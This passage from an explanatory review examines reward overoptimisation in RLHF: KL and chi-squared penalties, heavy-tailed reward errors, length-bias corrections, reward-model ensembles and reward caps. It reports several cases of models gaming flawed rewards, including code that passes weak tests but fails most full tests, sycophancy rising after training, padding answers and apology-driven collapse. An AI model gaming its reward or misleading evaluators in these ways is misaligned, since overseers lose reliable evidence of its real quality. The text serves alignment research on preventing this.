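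Tasks with checkable answers avoid part of the problem, because a persuasive wrong answer gets no reward if the check is sound. When Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness, the models improved and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. But their main programming experiment also used an automatic check as the reward, and its two easy tests were not enough to ensure that programs were correct. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the program written before RLHF passed 58.3% and had an error that was easier to find.

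Checkable rewards also cover only part of what people want, and Wang and colleagues warn that this can encourage a model to misuse its tools. Two of the models Yang and colleagues studied finished their training on checkable tasks, and their sycophancy scores were higher afterwards in five of six comparisons. Most of the increases were small, but the largest was nearly 12 points, on a benchmark that measures how often a model agrees with users' opinions.

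## Does a penalty for departing from the original model prevent the failure?

However good the labels are, people can judge only a tiny share of the answers that a model could give. A reward model tends to be most accurate on answers like those, which usually come from the original model or one close to it. This is the reason for the usual KL penalty, with which training maximises

(average of V under π) − β × D_KL(π ‖ π₀)

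where π₀ is the original model, π is the optimised one and β sets the strength of the penalty.

### How the penalty changes each answer's probability

Suppose that a developer moves a little probability from answer A to answer B. For each unit moved, the average proxy score rises by V(B) − V(A), and the penalty rises by β times the difference between log(π(B)/π₀(B)) and log(π(A)/π₀(A)). At the optimum, the gain and the cost are equal for every pair of answers, because otherwise a further move would help. So log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must equal V(y)/β plus a constant, which gives the formula behind direct preference optimisation (DPO):

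π(y) = π₀(y) exp(V(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best penalised model is therefore the original model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on its proxy score. The true objective U does not appear in the formula.

Suppose the original model gives a good answer half the time and a bad answer half the time, and the proxy wrongly scores the good one 0.4 and the bad one 0.6. With a penalty weight of β = 1, the good answer's share falls to 45%. With β = 0.1 it falls to 12%, and with β = 0.05 to 2%. The penalty limits the shift towards the bad answer, but no value of β reverses it, because the original model gives both answers equally often and so the penalty does not favour either. If the proxy had ranked them correctly, the same penalty would have limited the improvement by just as much.

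Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, applies the formula to a reward that combines an output's quality, meaning the probability that it is acceptable, with a spurious feature. This feature is favoured in the preference data but does not make an output acceptable. Penalised training multiplies the output's probability by one factor for quality and another for the spurious feature. If the feature is unrelated to quality, its factor has the same average at every level of quality, so it doesn't favour bad outputs. If bad outputs have more of the feature, its factor favours them and can outweigh the factor for quality as β shrinks.

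In Gans's example, the original model gives two ordinary outputs 49% of the time each and a third output 2% of the time. Their probabilities of being acceptable are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but their proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst output scores highest. Gans shows that average acceptability falls from 0.743 towards 0.4 as β approaches zero. Applying the formula at intermediate values shows that it rises first:

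| β | KL divergence (nats) | Share of the worst output | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 4% | 0.82 |
| 0.035 | 0.60 | 7% | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 23% | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 2.3 | 69% | 0.55 |
| 0.0025 | 3.8 | 99% | 0.40 |

A well-chosen penalty is useful here, since β = 0.035 gives a better result than either no optimisation or unlimited optimisation. But when β is below about 0.008, the optimised model is worse than the original. A developer who sees only the proxy score cannot tell where that point is, because the score keeps rising as β falls. Gans recommends a larger β as a precaution when developers have to build preferences into the model itself.

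### What happened when researchers varied the penalty

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues tested several penalty strengths, using a language model and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL divergence from the original model, the penalised runs reached higher proxy scores than the unpenalised one, but their gold scores were not measurably better. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, so its effect on the gold score was like that of stopping an unpenalised run early.

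The formula helps to explain this result. Of all the models at a given KL divergence, the reweighted one has the highest average proxy score, so a penalty should help training to raise the proxy score with less divergence. Whether the extra proxy score reflects a real improvement depends on the reward model, and in this experiment it apparently did not.

Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm. Their unpenalised runs were also partly restrained, because the algorithm they used, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), discourages large departures from a recent version of the model, which indirectly slows its drift from the original. This restraint seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty did, and they could not explain why.

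### When the errors are heavy-tailed

The penalty can fail much more badly if the proxy greatly overrates a few rare outputs. Moving a small amount of probability, p, to an output with original probability q adds about p × log(p/q) nats to the penalty. Suppose an output has an original probability of 10⁻¹² and the proxy overrates it by a million points. Moving 0.1% of the probability to it adds about 0.02 nats to the penalty and 1,000 points to the average proxy score. The other 99.9% of the model's outputs are distributed as before, so the true objective hardly changes unless the rare output is extraordinarily good or bad.

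With β = 1, the penalty takes only 0.02 points off the gain of 1,000. The exact optimum is worse, because it gives that output most of the probability for any β below about 36,000. At that β, if one answer deserved a score 10 points higher than another, training would raise its probability relative to the other by only 0.03%. A penalty strong enough to suppress the error would therefore also prevent almost all useful learning.

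*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. If the original model's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target average proxy score, however high, and any limit on KL divergence, however close to zero, some model exceeds the target while staying within the limit.

Their proof increases the total probability of all outputs that score above some high threshold t to c/t, where c is a fixed number. Since these outputs each score more than t, they contribute at least c to the average. The cost is about (c/t) × log(1/p), where p is the original probability of scoring above t. A heavy tail means that log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks towards zero as t rises. The table shows the cost in nats when c is 10, which raises the average proxy score by at least 10 points in every case:

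| Threshold t | New share of outputs above t | Power-law scores | Exponential scores | Normal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10 | 5 million |

The power-law scores exceed any number x above 1 with probability x⁻³, the exponential scores have a mean of 1, and the normal scores have a standard deviation of 1. Only the power law is heavy-tailed. With normal scores, the penalty for making extreme outputs more common is large enough to work as intended.

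Kwa and colleagues also prove that if true values are light-tailed, the optimised model's average true value approaches the original model's as the KL divergence between them shrinks to zero. The average proxy score can therefore grow without limit while people gain nothing. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the optimised model need not be worse than the original. The results apply to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text, and changing the probabilities of individual tokens can produce any reweighting of whole answers.

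The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training will produce them. With a fixed β, Kwa and colleagues think the proxy score and the KL divergence will more likely both grow, possibly with real improvement. They worry more about methods that hold the divergence near a fixed value, because improving ordinary answers and making severe errors more common then both use the same limited divergence. Based on an informal argument, they expect training to give up quality in ordinary answers when the errors offer much more reward.

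Developers could avoid heavy tails by capping the reward, but a cap can make the proxy worse. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares, where real profits and losses are heavy-tailed. A capped reward would give the agent no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

The penalty works well if the errors and the true values are light-tailed and independent of each other, and true value has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the average true value rises without limit as the penalty's weight, β, approaches zero.

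This result requires the errors to be independent of true value, not just to average zero at every true value. In one of their examples, true values follow a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact except for options with true values between −1 and 1, where its errors are normal with a variance of 4. Very high scores then come almost entirely from errors on these options. The average true value of the selected options therefore stays at about 1 or below however strict the selection, even though no error has a heavy tail.

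To find out which case real systems resemble, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores on random sequences and Starling's scores on the Llama texts both looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random sequences were harder to interpret and included one outlier that could suggest a heavy tail.

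Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored only a couple of points above a typical text, and the Llama model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A model trained to produce it 1% of the time would diverge from the original by about 13 nats, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. Best-of-n sampling with about 1.7 million drafts would produce the same divergence and raise the average reward far more.

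These measurements are reassuring about the two models, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. The measurements are also of the proxy score, whereas the theorem that guarantees improvement requires light-tailed errors. Light-tailed scores suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, but do not prove it.

The measurements also do not explain why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall at all. Kwa and colleagues favour the explanation that errors depend on quality, so the outputs a reward model most overrates tend to be bad. It is also possible that a better search would find heavy tails in open reward models, or that OpenAI's reward models had heavy tails even though these two did not. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

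### Penalising the ratio instead of its logarithm

KL divergence is cheap to evade because it uses the logarithm of how much more probable an output has become. Making an output a billion times more probable increases that logarithm by only about 21. The *chi-squared divergence* uses the ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = (average of π(y)/π₀(y) under π) − 1

Moving 0.1% of the probability to the overrated output in the example gives a KL divergence of 0.02 but a chi-squared divergence of about a million.

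In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking and then use this divergence to limit it. They count a reward as a proxy only if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations and actions that some base policy produces. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition is narrower than that of Skalse and colleagues, who call a proxy hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders. It excludes policies that improve on the base policy by less than hoped, and the optimisation of a score that was unrelated to the goal from the start.

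One example is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars can influence the flow. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times when people drive normally. But the cars trained to maximise it blocked the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway moved faster while the cars behind the blockage never got on.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much the true objective improves. Let v be the gain in the average proxy score and u the gain in the average true value, each measured in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

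u ≥ ( v − √((1 − r²) χ²) ) / r

The standardised proxy equals r times the standardised true value plus an uncorrelated leftover with variance 1 − r². Changing the policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The leftover can therefore account for at most √((1 − r²) χ²) of the proxy's gain, and the rest must come from the true value.

The guarantee requires the base policy to give some probability to everything the optimised policy does. Language models usually meet this condition, because they give almost any text some tiny probability. But if that probability is too small, χ² becomes so large that the bound is too loose to guarantee anything.

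Best-of-n has a chi-squared divergence of (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). If the proxy scores are normally distributed and r is 0.9, the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.35 standard deviations for the best of 2 drafts and 0.71 for the best of 10. For the best of 100 the bound is negative, so it cannot rule out a result worse than the original model's.

The theorem suggests a penalty of λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). A developer who can't observe U has to estimate r, and the estimate can miss the errors that matter. Suppose the proxy is perfect except for the output overrated by a million points, and true values have a standard deviation of 1. That output doubles the variance of the proxy and lowers r to 0.71. The right λ is then 1, and the penalty of 1,000 cancels the gain of 1,000. But a developer who checked a million outputs would almost certainly not see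 the overrated one, and so would measure a correlation of 1 and set the penalty to zero.

### Experiments with the chi-squared penalty

A penalty can compare either the choices two policies make in each situation or how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. Laidlaw and colleagues call these frequencies the *occupancy measure*. The difference matters when small changes accumulate. In their simulation of insulin treatment, the proxy gives too much weight to saving money. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time makes choices close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on choices alone can guarantee a true improvement in general. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two comparisons are equivalent.

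They compared the penalties in five settings. In the chatbot setting, a large reward model stood in for the true objective and a smaller one was the proxy. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with higher numbers better:

| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL, choices | χ², choices | KL, occupancy | χ², occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as choices | same as choices |
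| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Every penalty did far better than no penalty. This is compatible with the finding that a penalty works like early stopping, because the unpenalised runs continued well past the point where their true reward fell below the base policy's.

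The choice of divergence mattered less. In the chatbot setting, chi-squared beat KL by 0.13 points, about half the standard deviation between runs using the KL penalty (0.27). The large gains in the insulin setting came from penalising occupancy, and were nearly as large with KL. Chi-squared was much better than KL only in the tomato-watering setting, a toy problem on a small grid.

These results probably also overstate how well all the penalties work. The table shows each penalty at the strength that produced the most true reward, but a developer who cannot measure the true reward could not choose the strength that way. Laidlaw and colleagues found, however, that the chi-squared and occupancy penalties tended to work over a wider range of strengths, so a poor choice would do less harm with these penalties. The chatbot's "true" reward was itself only another reward model, and they found that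 enough optimisation could exploit it too.

### A guarantee for training on comparisons

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies the chi-squared penalty to DPO. DPO represents an answer's reward as β times log(π/π₀). The paper's method, χPO, instead uses β times (π/π₀ + log(π/π₀)), which corresponds to adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. χPO also limits how large the differences in this implied reward can get.

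The chi-squared term greatly reduces how much more probable an overrated answer can become. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, a KL penalty alone lets an answer become up to about 22,000 times as probable as it was under the original model. With the chi-squared term added, the limit is about 11 times, up to a constant factor.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example that has four possible answers and n comparisons. The original model gives a safe answer, worth 0.5, half the time. There are also two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other 0, and the model gives each with probability 1/(2n). The rest of the time, it gives a fourth answer, worth 0. The developer knows all this except which rare answer is worth 1. With 1,000 comparisons, there is about a 14% chance that none includes either rare answer. The developer then cannot tell from the data which one is better,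 and training may pick the wrong one.

Suppose that it does, and that β is 0.05. With a KL penalty alone, the optimum gives the worthless answer 96% of the probability. With the chi-squared term added, it gives the safe answer 99.5% and the worthless one 0.5%. The KL penalty alone works best with β at about 0.14, but even then the safe answer gets only about 94%. A weaker penalty lets the mistaken reward move too much probability to the worthless answer, and a stronger one leaves too much on the fourth answer.

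Their theorem compares the model that χPO produces with any other model the developer might have wanted. The χPO model's true reward falls short of the other model's by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of preference comparisons and C is one plus the chi-squared divergence of the other model from the original. The data therefore needs to cover only that other model well. For DPO, the number of preference comparisons needed can depend on the worst-covered model that training might produce, even if the data covers a good model well. The theorem does not guarantee that χPO will find an excellent answer that the original model almost never gives, because C would then be enormous.

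The theorem also assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the language model can represent the best penalised solution, and that the implied rewards have a limited range. The constant in the bound grows exponentially with the range of the true rewards, so the bound may be far too loose for a developer to use in deciding how many comparisons to collect. To get the best rate, the developer must choose β according to C, though a fixed β gives a somewhat weaker guarantee for every comparison model at once. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can offer the same kind of guarantee for preferences in general, which may not fit any single score, as when people prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

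Under those assumptions, χPO protects against errors caused by having too few comparisons of some answers. It doesn't protect against raters' consistent mistakes, because the theorem assumes that the reward behind people's choices is the true one.

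## Do corrections for known biases and for uncertainty repair the reward model?

A penalty for moving away from the original model limits how far training can exploit a faulty score, but does not fix the fault. Developers can instead correct the reward model, either by removing a bias they have noticed or by lowering scores that are uncertain. A good correction would raise the highest true score that optimisation reaches, rather than only delay the same peak. It would also keep the true score from falling as optimisation continues, and reduce faults its designers did not have in mind.

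A better result at the end of one training run does not by itself show any of these, because a correction that only slows optimisation may leave the run nearer the peak of the same curve.

### How much of the improvement is length?

Length is the best-studied bias. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains people's judgements of long answers to questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by users' votes, and RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote better and worse replies on instruction. Reinforcement learning lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

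To separate the effect of length from other effects, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bands, so about 2% of the gain came from something other than length. The share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already close to the length limit. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few answers had similar lengths before and after training. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%.

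They also replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length, 1 − |length/L − 1|, which is highest when an answer has the target length L. The table shows how often a simulated judge preferred each method's answers to the original model's:

| Dataset | Learned reward model | Length formula | Longest of 8 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
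| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The judges were OpenAI models, which may favour long answers. But this bias can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT and RLCD the longest of eight drafts was longer than the formula's answers and did much worse. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target. Without the penalty, the formula's win rate on RLCD fell to 51%. Length can therefore bring real improvements, and a correction that removes every effect of length may remove them too.

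### Subtracting length from the score

The simplest correction lowers the reward as answers get longer. Singhal and colleagues added σ(1 − length/N) to each reward, where σ is the recent standard deviation of rewards and N is a length they did not want answers to exceed. If σ is 1 and N is 200, a 100-token answer gains half a point and a 300-token answer loses half a point.

On WebGPT and Stack, training with this penalty failed to raise the reward. On RLCD, it shortened the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, but the judge preferred the resulting answers to those from ordinary training only 44% of the time. The figure for the original model was 37%, so adding the penalty lost about half of the improvement from ordinary training. A plausible reason is that the penalty treats useful details and empty sentences alike.

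Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, tried to remove the bias while training the reward model. They gave it two final layers, or heads, which read the same internal representation of an answer. One produces a quality score Q and the other a length score S. Training minimises

(loss on the comparisons, using Q + S) + |corr(Q, length)| − corr(S, length) + |w_Q · w_S|

where corr is the correlation across a batch of answers, and w_Q and w_S are the weights of the two heads. The sum Q + S has to predict people's choices. The correlation terms push everything related to length into S, and the last term keeps the heads from relying on the same features. Developers then discard S and optimise Q alone.

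This reduced the rank correlation between score and length from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on new comparisons fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. The bias did not disappear, however, as the accuracy on two kinds of pair shows:

| Reward model | Preferred answer is longer | Preferred answer is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| Quality head only | 82.4% | 45.4% |

People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. Simple arithmetic then implies that the ordinary reward model scored the longer answer higher in about 78% of pairs and the corrected one in about 73%, still more often than people preferred it. The near-zero correlation probably doesn't reveal this because it compares answers to many different prompts, and a score can be unrelated to length across prompts while still favouring the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

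The correction nevertheless produced better models. Chen and colleagues compared models whose answers had similar average lengths, so that a judge's preference for long answers could not decide the result. GPT-4 rated the models trained on the quality head above those trained on an ordinary reward model, even though the ordinary runs could also use a length penalty and had a larger tuning budget. Eight students judged answers to 60 prompts at each of three lengths and also preferred the corrected models, by a margin that grew with length.

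This is good evidence of higher quality at a given length. It doesn't show whether quality eventually declines, because Chen and colleagues evaluated only a few points in each run and had no gold reward model. Their method also needs a measurable stand-in for each fault it removes. Tokens are easy to count, but nobody has an equally simple count of flattery or invented evidence. They leave other kinds of reward hacking to future work.

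### Changing the examples

Another approach is to change the comparisons so that the bias no longer helps predict which answer is preferred. Singhal and colleagues tried two versions. The first balanced the data by discarding comparisons until the preferred answer was shorter by a given amount as often as it was longer by that amount. The second, random pairing, added comparisons between the rejected answer to one prompt and a preferred answer to another. It labelled the rejected answer as better because that answer at least addressed the right prompt.

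Random pairing doesn't target length, but it probably works against it, because the off-topic answers come from the preferred side of the data and so tend to be longer. The table gives the reward model's accuracy, followed by the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt:

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70.0%, 0.55 | 80.0%, 0.67 |
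| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| With random pairs | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80.0%, 0.43 |

Balancing removed the correlation on WebGPT, but the resulting reward model was hardly better than guessing. On RLCD, balancing lowered accuracy and most of the correlation remained. Random pairing roughly halved the correlation on WebGPT and reduced it by about a third on the other two datasets, without lowering accuracy.

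Neither the balanced reward model nor random pairing improved the trained language model on every dataset. On Stack, the balanced reward model was eight points less accurate than the ordinary one, yet it produced a better language model, which won 57% of comparisons with the ordinarily trained model. Its answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the original model. Random pairing won 58% of comparisons on Stack without shortening the answers, but 49% on WebGPT and 44% on RLCD.

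Singhal and colleagues suggest that length bias persists because reward models learn little from most comparisons and become confident on a few easy ones, where the longer answer was usually preferred. The datasets themselves are not extremely lopsided, since always choosing the longer answer predicts only 56% to 63% of the labels. But when the models were confidently wrong, they had nearly always chosen the longer answer.

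A later method, RRM, extends the idea behind random pairing. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes RRM as separating preferences by whether they depend on the prompt and retraining the reward model on an enlarged dataset. This could reduce faults that nobody has listed, such as rewarding bullet points whatever the question. It would do less about faults that depend on the prompt, such as rewarding agreement with an opinion the user has just expressed.

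Counterfactual examples are more specific. A developer changes one feature of an answer and keeps the rest. If the change introduces a factual error, the new version is labelled as worse, and if it only adds headings, the two versions are labelled as equally good. These labels give the reward model direct evidence about what should affect the score. But a person or another model has to decide which features matter, and the examples can't vary a feature that nobody has thought of.

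An *information bottleneck* does not require a list of known biases. It penalises the reward model for keeping information about an answer in its internal representation, so that only information that helps predict preferences enough to outweigh the penalty is worth keeping. This should remove details that happened to fit a few training examples. It does not protect against a bias that the raters really have. If they favour longer answers, length helps to predict their choices and takes very little information to represent, so a bottleneck may well keep it while discarding subtler signs of quality.

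### Using disagreement between reward models

Corrections for uncertainty can be applied without identifying the reward model's specific fault. The usual method is to train an *ensemble*, several reward models for the same task, and to distrust answers on which they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining the scores. The first takes their mean. The second takes the lowest, so an answer scores well only if every model scores it highly. The third takes the mean and subtracts λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets how heavily disagreement is penalised.

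Suppose three reward models score a sound answer and two bad ones, with λ = 0.5:

| Answer | True value | Three scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 6 | 5, 6, 7 | 6 | 5 | 5.7 |
| Bad, models disagree | 1 | 15, 3, 3 | 7 | 3 | −9 |
| Bad, shared error | 2 | 8, 9, 10 | 9 | 8 | 8.7 |

If the choice is between the sound answer and the one the models disagree about, the mean selects the bad answer, because a single large error raises that answer's average score above 6. The minimum and the variance penalty both select the sound one. But if the answer with the shared error is available, all three rules select it. The models' scores for that answer are as close together as their scores for the sound one, so their disagreement doesn't reveal the error.

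Caution can also penalise good answers. An unusually good answer worth 8 might score 12, 6 and 6 because only one model detects how good it is. Its variance is 8, so the variance penalty reduces its score from 8 to 4 and ranks it below the ordinary sound answer. Using the minimum score, 6, still ranks it first.

Coste and colleagues tested these rules with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and ensembles of five much smaller reward models, most of them with 44 million parameters. The five members shared the same pretrained model and the same comparisons, and differed only in the random starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among human raters.

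The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 drafts, or 8.4 nats. The gold score did not fall when the ensemble used the minimum or the variance penalty, with or without flipped labels. When the ensemble used the mean, the gold score fell if labels were flipped. At the end of the search, the ensembles' gold scores were about 30% higher than the average for single reward models with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with flipped labels. These figures compare final scores, so they reflect both any rise in the peak and the decline that the ensembles avoided.

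Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, using the ensemble's minimum score or penalising its variance reduced the decline in the gold score but did not remove it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented the decline over 3,000 training steps, with no noticeable loss of performance. With a single reward model, preventing the decline took a weight of 0.2, and the final gold score was much lower. The ensemble therefore let the language model move further from its starting point while still improving, which a stronger KL penalty could not do.

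With flipped labels, the variance between the five models' scores grew during training by a factor of about 2.5 when training maximised the mean, but by only about 20% under the variance penalty. This fits the explanation that ordinary optimisation had been finding answers that some models overrated and others did not.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached the more guarded conclusion that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. They tested ensembles both in reinforcement learning and in choosing among finished answers. Optimising against one reward model did not necessarily raise the score given by another trained on the same data, because two such models can differ greatly on the answers that optimisation finds. Ensembles of separately pretrained models reduced this problem more than ensembles whose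 members differed only in the final stage of training, and both kinds beat a single reward model. But some kinds of reward hacking persisted even with the more varied ensembles, because every member made similar errors.

The two sets of results are compatible. An ensemble can remove errors that its members do not share, and Coste and colleagues' experiment contained many of these. The flipped labels were random, so they did not train the reward models to prefer any particular kind of answer, and the gold model's remaining labels were correct by definition. Labels from real raters who favour confident or lengthy answers would have given all five members the same bias, which the variance between them would not have revealed. Shared errors may also have caused part of the decline that remained under reinforcement learning, though the experiment didn't test this.

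Combining reward models helps much less when they share errors. Suppose each of five models greatly overrates one bad answer in 100. If their errors are independent, all five overrate the same bad answer only once in ten billion. If a tenth of each model's errors are common to all, all five overrate one bad answer in 1,000, and a set of 12,500 drafts could easily include one. Adding a sixth model would hardly change that rate. Coste and colleagues found little difference between ensembles of four and five models, although diminishing returns would also be expected for other reasons.

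An ensemble of independent reward models takes a lot of memory and computation, because each member needs its own. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces both by sharing one language model among the members and giving each its own final layer. It uses the lowest of the members' scores as the combined score. Sharing a language model also gives the members more in common. *UMM-RM* (2025) reports that researchers who compared shared designs found that separate final layers protected less well against reward hacking than LoRA ensembles, in which each member also has its own small set of adjustments inside the language model. The ensembles that need the least memory and computation may therefore lose some of the diversity that makes ensembles useful.

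*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes a way to estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. Huang, Xia and colleagues use the model's internal representation to check whether a new answer resembles those in the training data. This can flag an answer unlike any that people compared, but not a long, flattering answer of a kind they often saw and wrongly preferred. The reward model has plenty of data on such answers, so its estimated uncertainty is low even though its score is wrong.

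### Capping high scores

Reward shaping changes how training uses a score without changing the reward model. One version caps the score, so an answer gains nothing by exceeding the limit. If the highest scores mostly come from errors in the reward model, the cap removes much of the incentive to pursue those scores.

The three-answer example from the start shows how a cap interacts with a KL penalty. The proxy gives A 7 points, B 6 and the bad answer C 9, and the original model produces C once in a thousand times. With a penalty weight of β = 0.2, the best penalised model produces C about 44 times as often as A. A cap at 6.5 gives A and C equal scores, so the penalised model keeps them in their original proportions, with A about 500 times as common as C. But the cap also shrinks the difference between A and B from 1 point to 0.5, which makes A only about 12 times as common as B after training,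 instead of about 148 times. A cap at 6 would give A and B equal scores.

Chen and colleagues found that a suitable cap gave better answers at lengths close to the original model's, but a tight one could prevent the model from learning what made good answers better. They found no simple rule for choosing the cap. With a cap in place, the strength of the KL penalty made little difference, and it became harder to find the best limit on how far each training update could move the model. A developer who cannot measure the true objective has to guess where high scores stop indicating quality.

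### A reward model that reads the language model's internal states

A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the language model changes, because more and more of the answers it scores are unlike those it was trained on. Huang, Xia and colleagues describe a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Through trial and error, the language model being trained with it produced more and more apologies, until training collapsed.

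A method called R2M adapts the reward model during training. The reward model receives the text of an answer and the internal states that the language model computed while processing it. A small added component picks out useful information from these states and combines it with the reward model's representation of the answer. After each round, R2M updates only this component and the reward model's final scoring layer, to save computation.

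The idea rests on evidence that internal states can be used to tell answers that exploit the reward from ordinary ones. For each of 100 prompts, the researchers picked eight answers that exploited the reward and eight that did not. The average similarity of internal states was 0.67 among exploiting answers and 0.75 among ordinary ones, but only 0.45 between the two groups.

R2M improved results on both tasks tested. With R2M, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model won 34.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat answers that adjusts for length, against 28.4% with the same training algorithm and a fixed reward model. R2M also made its answers shorter. On summaries of Reddit posts, a smaller model's win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. Replacing the internal states with random noise reduced the AlpacaEval result to 25.4%, so the states themselves seem to matter. The reward model's accuracy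 on new comparisons rose from 72.3% to between 77% and 79%.

R2M's weakness is that its new labels come from the current reward model, not from new human judgements. For each prompt, it labels the highest-scoring answer as better than the lowest-scoring one and trains the reward model on that pair. A further term in the loss widens the gaps between scores. If apologies already earn the highest scores, these updates make the reward model favour them even more. The internal states contain information that could separate the two kinds of answer, but the labels don't show which kind people want. The paper uses the apology case to explain the problem and doesn't report R2M correcting it.

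Wang and colleagues argue that when a language model and its evaluator keep adapting to each other, as they do in such methods, the two often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. R2M's higher win rates show that this did not ruin training over the runs tested. The language model also moved further from its original behaviour than it did under the fixed reward model, which makes the improvement more impressive. But the R2M researchers report no independent measure of quality throughout training, so their results don't show whether quality peaked and began to fall.

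### Does each correction lead to the next loophole?

Yudkowsky calls the general objection to corrections of this kind the *nearest unblocked strategy*. If an optimiser's highest-scoring plan is bad and its designers add a penalty to rule it out, the next plan it finds may be a close variant that avoids the penalty and does much the same harm. Hibbard's 2004 rule about the dead removed one way of raising average happiness and left others open. In the translation experiments, banning very short outputs led exact search to choose many that were barely long enough.

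How much a correction achieves depends on what share of the faults it covers. Take the earlier model in which one option in 10,000 has a very high score and a true value of −1, and suppose that these faulty options come in ten equally common kinds:

| Kinds removed | Faulty options | Highest average U | Draws at the peak | Average U after a million draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 2.0 | about 650 | −1 |
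| One | 1 in 11,000 | 2.0 | about 720 | −1 |
| Nine | 1 in 100,000 | 2.4 | about 5,000 | −1 |

Removing one kind changes almost nothing, which is consistent with the objection. Removing nine raises the peak and allows a search nearly eight times as large before results get worse. But a search of a million draws still ends at −1, because it almost always finds the one remaining kind. The objection therefore holds for exact optimisers and very large searches, but overstates the problem for limited ones.

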